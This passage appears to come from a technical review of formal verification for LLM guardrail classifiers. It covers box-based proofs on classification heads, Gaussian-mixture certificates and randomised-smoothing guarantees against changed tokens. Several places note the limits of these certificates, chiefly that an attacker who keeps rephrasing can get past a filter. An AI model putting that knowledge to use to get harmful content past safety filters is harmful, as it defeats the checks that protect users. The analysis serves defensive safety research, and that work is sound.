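In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied boxes like those in the chatbot studies to filters that flag harmful messages, which they call guardrail classifiers. They took their method of drawing boxes from the ANTONIO library, which one of the four researchers, Luca Arnaboldi, had also worked on. They collected thousands of texts already labelled harmful, rather than using paraphrases, and drew regions around large groups of them. This avoids the errors of a paraphrasing model, but makes the regions depend on the dataset's labels and on how the classifier itself represents each text.

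### Moving the proof to the last layer

The group fine-tuned three language models as filters: BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model turns a text into a vector x, and a final stage called the classification head turns that vector into a score between 0 and 1:

f(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ is the sigmoid. The filter flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Kezins and colleagues verify only the head, so their regions are sets of vectors x. They call the space of these vectors the pre-activation space because it comes just before the sigmoid.

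Verification is easy there because the sigmoid always rises with z, so the lowest score in a box is at the corner where w·x + b is lowest. The formula given earlier for a linear classifier gives that minimum, and the box passes if the score at that corner is above τ. The head has no ReLU units, so the check involves no case splitting or loose bounds, and a box fails only if at least one vector in it scores τ or lower.

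For Llama-3.1-8B, x has 4,096 entries, so the head has 4,097 parameters. The chatbot studies verified a network of almost the same size (about 4,200 parameters). In both cases, the proof does not cover the much larger language model that supplies the input.

Casadio and colleagues used a fixed encoder, so their boxes stayed in place when they retrained the small network. Kezins and colleagues trained the language model together with the head, so retraining moved the vectors and the boxes around them. Their results for the three filters therefore concern three different sets of regions. A filter's mistakes also affect its regions. If the model places a harmful text among harmless ones, the box around the harmful texts stretches to include it.

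### Boxes around thousands of texts

The filters were trained on AEGIS 2.0, a dataset covering many kinds of AI safety risk. The regions and tests came from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech and harmless text. Kezins and colleagues used 10,000 harmful prompt-and-reply pairs from it and 100 benign ones. "Harmful" therefore means toxic here, and the group notes that the certificates don't cover other dangers, such as help with weapons or self-harm.

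The first kind of region is a single box around all 10,000 exchanges, after the same rotation that ANTONIO uses. The group kept all the dimensions and rotated the weights w in the same way, which leaves every score unchanged. For the second kind, it sorted the exchanges with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that finds dense clusters and leaves out isolated points, and drew a box around each cluster. The smallest cluster allowed was 500 exchanges for BERT, 350 for GPT-2 and 25 for Llama.

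In the identity and medical studies, each box surrounded one sentence and its variants, and the result was the percentage of boxes proved. Kezins and colleagues instead report one verdict for each set of boxes. The verdict is SAT if some vector in the region scores at or below the threshold, and UNSAT if none does.

They tested each filter at two thresholds. The "optimal" threshold best balances catching harmful exchanges with passing benign ones. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score among 100 harmful test exchanges, so recall on those exchanges is 100% by design.

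| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Recall / precision at that threshold | 86% / 93% | 85% / 77% | 100% / 97% |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Recall / precision at that threshold | 100% / 63% | 100% / 55% | 100% / 97% |
| One box, either threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Several boxes, either threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
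| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful exchanges | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Probabilistic certificate, optimal threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Probabilistic certificate, pessimistic threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

No set of boxes passed. This resembles the chatbot studies, where boxes around large groups of sentences almost never passed either.

The group also checked how well the boxes fit harmful text in general. It built them from 9,900 of the harmful exchanges and counted how many of the other 100 fell inside. The single box contained 83% of these for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. Splitting the Llama box into several raised this to at most 28%. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model's representations of harm are spread over a large, scattered area.

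The number of dimensions may explain much of this. A new exchange falls outside the box if it sets a new minimum or maximum in any dimension. With 9,900 earlier exchanges, the chance of that is about 1 in 5,000 per dimension. If the dimensions varied independently, the box would contain about 86% of new exchanges in 768 dimensions, the size of the standard GPT-2, and about 44% in Llama's 4,096. Fitting the rotation to the same exchanges probably lowers the Llama figure further, because it finds directions in which those points happen to lie close together. So a low figure for Llama was likely even if its harmful texts were no more scattered than GPT-2's.

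### Whether SAT means a safety hole

Kezins and colleagues call each SAT result a "safety hole", meaning that harmful content could get past the filter. But the vector their calculation finds is a corner of the box, and they acknowledge that nobody can turn it back into text. In the earlier example with equal weights and widths, the worst corner's effect is about 20 times a typical corner's in 384 dimensions and 64 times in 4,096. Such a corner may be far from any vector that real text produces.

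The group answered this objection by running the filters on the exchanges used to build the boxes. Some of these exchanges scored far below both thresholds, as the table shows. The single box contains all 10,000 exchanges by construction, so each low-scoring exchange is a counterexample inside it made of real text. The embedding gap alone therefore does not explain the failures in the single boxes.

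However, ordinary testing found these failures. Scoring the 10,000 exchanges is enough to show that the single box must fail, without calculating its worst corner. Even if every exchange had scored well, the box might easily have failed because of its empty corners. We therefore learn very little about the filter from a SAT verdict on a box this large.

The experiments by Kezins and colleagues are poor evidence for their claim that red-teaming, in which people attack a system to try to break it, cannot replace verification, though the claim is true in principle. BERT and GPT-2 had already missed 14 and 15 of the 100 harmful test exchanges at their optimal thresholds. Llama missed none, but a classifier that misses about 3% of harmful exchanges, or 300 in 10,000, could still miss none in a sample of 100. A larger test would have been enough to reveal the problem.

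The verdicts for the sets of several boxes are less clearly linked to real text. HDBSCAN leaves out isolated points, and the lowest-scoring exchanges may be among them. Kezins and colleagues do not report how many boxes failed or whether any misclassified exchange lies inside a cluster's box. Some of these verdicts may rest entirely on vectors that match no text. In those cases, the embedding gap weakens a failed proof as it did for classifier B in the two-dimensional example.

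Some boxes also ought to fail. The GPT-2 box had a precision of 56% and contained 83 harmful test exchanges, which implies that it also contained about 65 of the 100 benign ones. The group instead describes precision as the share of benign exchanges left outside the box, which would put 44 inside. At its optimal threshold, the GPT-2 filter wrongly flags 25 benign exchanges. If both tests used the same benign exchanges, then even on the lower count the filter correctly passes at least 19 of those inside the box. An UNSAT verdict would have required the filter to flag those too, so SAT is partly a sign here that the filter works.

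The labels matter too. In one of the missed exchanges the group prints, the prompt is full of sexist generalisations, but the reply is a harmless, unrelated remark about local news articles. Whether the filter should flag this exchange depends on whether it is meant to judge the prompt or the reply.

A more useful experiment would rebuild the boxes using only the exchanges that the filter catches. A failure could then come only from the space between known texts, and researchers could look for real messages nearby. They could also make the boxes smaller and train the filters on the worst corners, since adversarial training increased the number of proofs in the chatbot studies. Kezins and colleagues trained their filters in the ordinary way. They also tested only filters they had built themselves, so the results are weak evidence about the filters that AI companies use in their products.

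### What the probabilistic certificates assume

The alternative to boxes is a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a cloud of points as a weighted sum of K bell-shaped distributions. Each distribution has a weight πₖ, a centre μₖ, and a covariance matrix Σₖ for how much the points spread in each direction and how the dimensions vary together. Kezins and colleagues fitted such a model to the 10,000 harmful exchanges and calculated how much of the model's probability lies on the correct side of the threshold.

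A linear score of a Gaussian vector is itself Gaussian, so this calculation is also short. The score before the sigmoid has mean w·μₖ + b and variance wᵀΣₖw in the k-th distribution. If t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) is the threshold before the sigmoid, and Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s, the certificate is

P = Σₖ πₖ [1 − Φ((t − w·μₖ − b) / √(wᵀΣₖw))].

The formula is exact for the fitted model, but P describes real harmful messages only if the model fits them well, and there are signs that it fits badly.

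BERT's certificate at the optimal threshold is 55%, but the filter caught 86 of the 100 harmful test exchanges at that threshold. That gap is far too large to be chance if the test exchanges are typical. For Llama, the bell-curve model puts 20% of harmful exchanges below a score of 0.80, yet none of the 100 test exchanges scored below that. The odds of this would be about one in five billion if they were random draws from the model. Either the test exchanges are unlike the 10,000 or the bell curves have the wrong shape.

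BERT's figure of 100% at the pessimistic threshold is also misleading. One of the exchanges used to fit the model scored 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13, so the figure can only be 100% after rounding. At that threshold, BERT flags 59 of the 100 benign exchanges.

The certificate for BERT uses a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, so it depends only on the mean and variance of the 10,000 scores before the sigmoid, and the high-dimensional model adds nothing. Counting how many of the 10,000 exchanges score above the threshold would be simpler. If they are a random sample of the harmful exchanges that matter, the count would estimate the filter's recall to within about one percentage point, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

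A full covariance matrix for Llama's 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million separate entries, too many to estimate for several Gaussians from 10,000 exchanges. The group therefore treated the dimensions as uncorrelated within each of three Gaussians. This can make the spread of scores too large or too small, so the certificate could be wrong in either direction.

The certificates also apply only to harmful messages drawn at random from the dataset's distribution. Someone trying to get past a filter chooses the wording and can keep changing it until a message gets through, so a filter with a 98% certificate might stop very few such people. The certified percentages are better read as estimates of recall on ToxiGen than as safety guarantees.

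### Certificates against changed words

Kezins and colleagues describe their work as the first formal safety analysis of guardrail classifiers, which is true only in a narrow sense of "formal". One of the earlier verification teams used a toxic-comment dataset in 2021, and *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certified filters for harmful requests by randomised smoothing.

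Randomised smoothing is the random-noise method mentioned earlier, here with the filter's scores averaged over the noisy copies. In one version, each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability β of being hidden behind a mask. Suppose an attacker changes d tokens. With probability βᵈ the masks hide every changed token, and the filter then sees exactly what it would have seen in the original message. If p is the average score for the original, the average for the changed message is therefore at least

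p − (1 − βᵈ).

Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1, so a guarantee against two changed tokens requires p above about 0.99. They estimated p from a million noisy copies of each message, and each guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

On 50 harmful requests, a filter made by prompting GPT-4o had an average guarantee of 2.00 changed tokens with masks and 2.02 when the noise replaced tokens at random. For Vicuna-7B, the averages were 1.00 and 1.02. These figures depend on a very low threshold, with the filter flagging any message whose average score is above 0.000046. At this setting, even a perfect filter could guarantee at most four changed tokens with masks, because 0.1⁵ is below the threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1, the average guarantee fell to zero in the settings they checked. They chose the low value by testing ordinary prompts, but caution that this does not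 show how many harmless messages the filter would flag in general use.

This approach improves on boxes because its guarantee covers the whole filter, including the language model, and applies to actual strings of tokens, so any counterexample would be readable text. But the guarantee covers only two changed tokens, and most rephrasings change more.

Larger guarantees would not necessarily solve this. Chen and colleagues estimate that, on average, one of their requests loses its harmful meaning once the information in about three tokens is removed. A filter that had to flag every message within three token changes of a harmful request would therefore flag some harmless ones. They conclude that the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed.

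*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to filters that read text and images together. Its test cases include memes whose picture and caption are harmless alone but hateful in combination. The paper proves that separate guarantees for the text and the image cannot simply be combined, because an attack can stay within both limits and still change the joint decision. Its guarantee covers a limited number of changed tokens plus limited changes to the image, so it doesn't cover free rephrasing either.

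*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to preserving meaning by using synonyms as the noise, but its certified results are for film reviews, news topics and maths problems, not for a safety filter. The guarantee covered an average of between 1.16 changed words for maths and 3.51 for news. The method also discards noisy copies whose embeddings fall outside the largest cluster. Like the cosine filter in the chatbot study, this step relies on the encoder to identify which rewordings kept their meaning.

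No published certificate for a safety filter seems to cover free rephrasing. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) addresses rewording directly, but for decisions about whether two texts are similar. For each sentence, its method uses one finite list of edits that keep the meaning and another of edits that change it. It then compares the squared distances to the farthest meaning-preserving edit and the nearest meaning-changing one. If the second is larger, the encoder separates the two lists around that sentence.

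The two-dimensional example fails this test. From the paraphrase at (0.2, 0.5), the squared distance to the farthest other paraphrase is 0.02, while the squared distance to the unrelated sentence at (0.28, 0.45) is only 0.0089. Any ball centered on that paraphrase that includes all the others therefore also includes the unrelated sentence. A designer could run the same check before drawing a paraphrase box. The check covers only the listed sentences, so a new message could still land in the wrong place.

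### Responses to the chatbot studies

Other researchers have mostly responded to the identity and medical studies by reusing parts of them. For example, Ladner and colleagues used the safeNLP benchmark, and Kezins and colleagues used the rotated boxes. There seems to be little or no published criticism of the relabelled datasets, the paraphrases, or what the proofs mean for users.

Kezins and colleagues come closest to criticism when they say that verifying only the head avoids the approximation errors and size limits of standard verifiers. This works because the head is linear, and the chatbot classifiers could have been linear too. The linear classifier of 2022, which used all 384 numbers, was about as accurate on identity questions as the later network with 30 inputs. For such a classifier, the formula for the worst corner would give an exact verdict on every paraphrase box without Marabou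 or ERAN, and without discarding 354 dimensions. However, the worst corners would be more extreme in 384 dimensions, so the linear classifier might pass fewer boxes than the small network.
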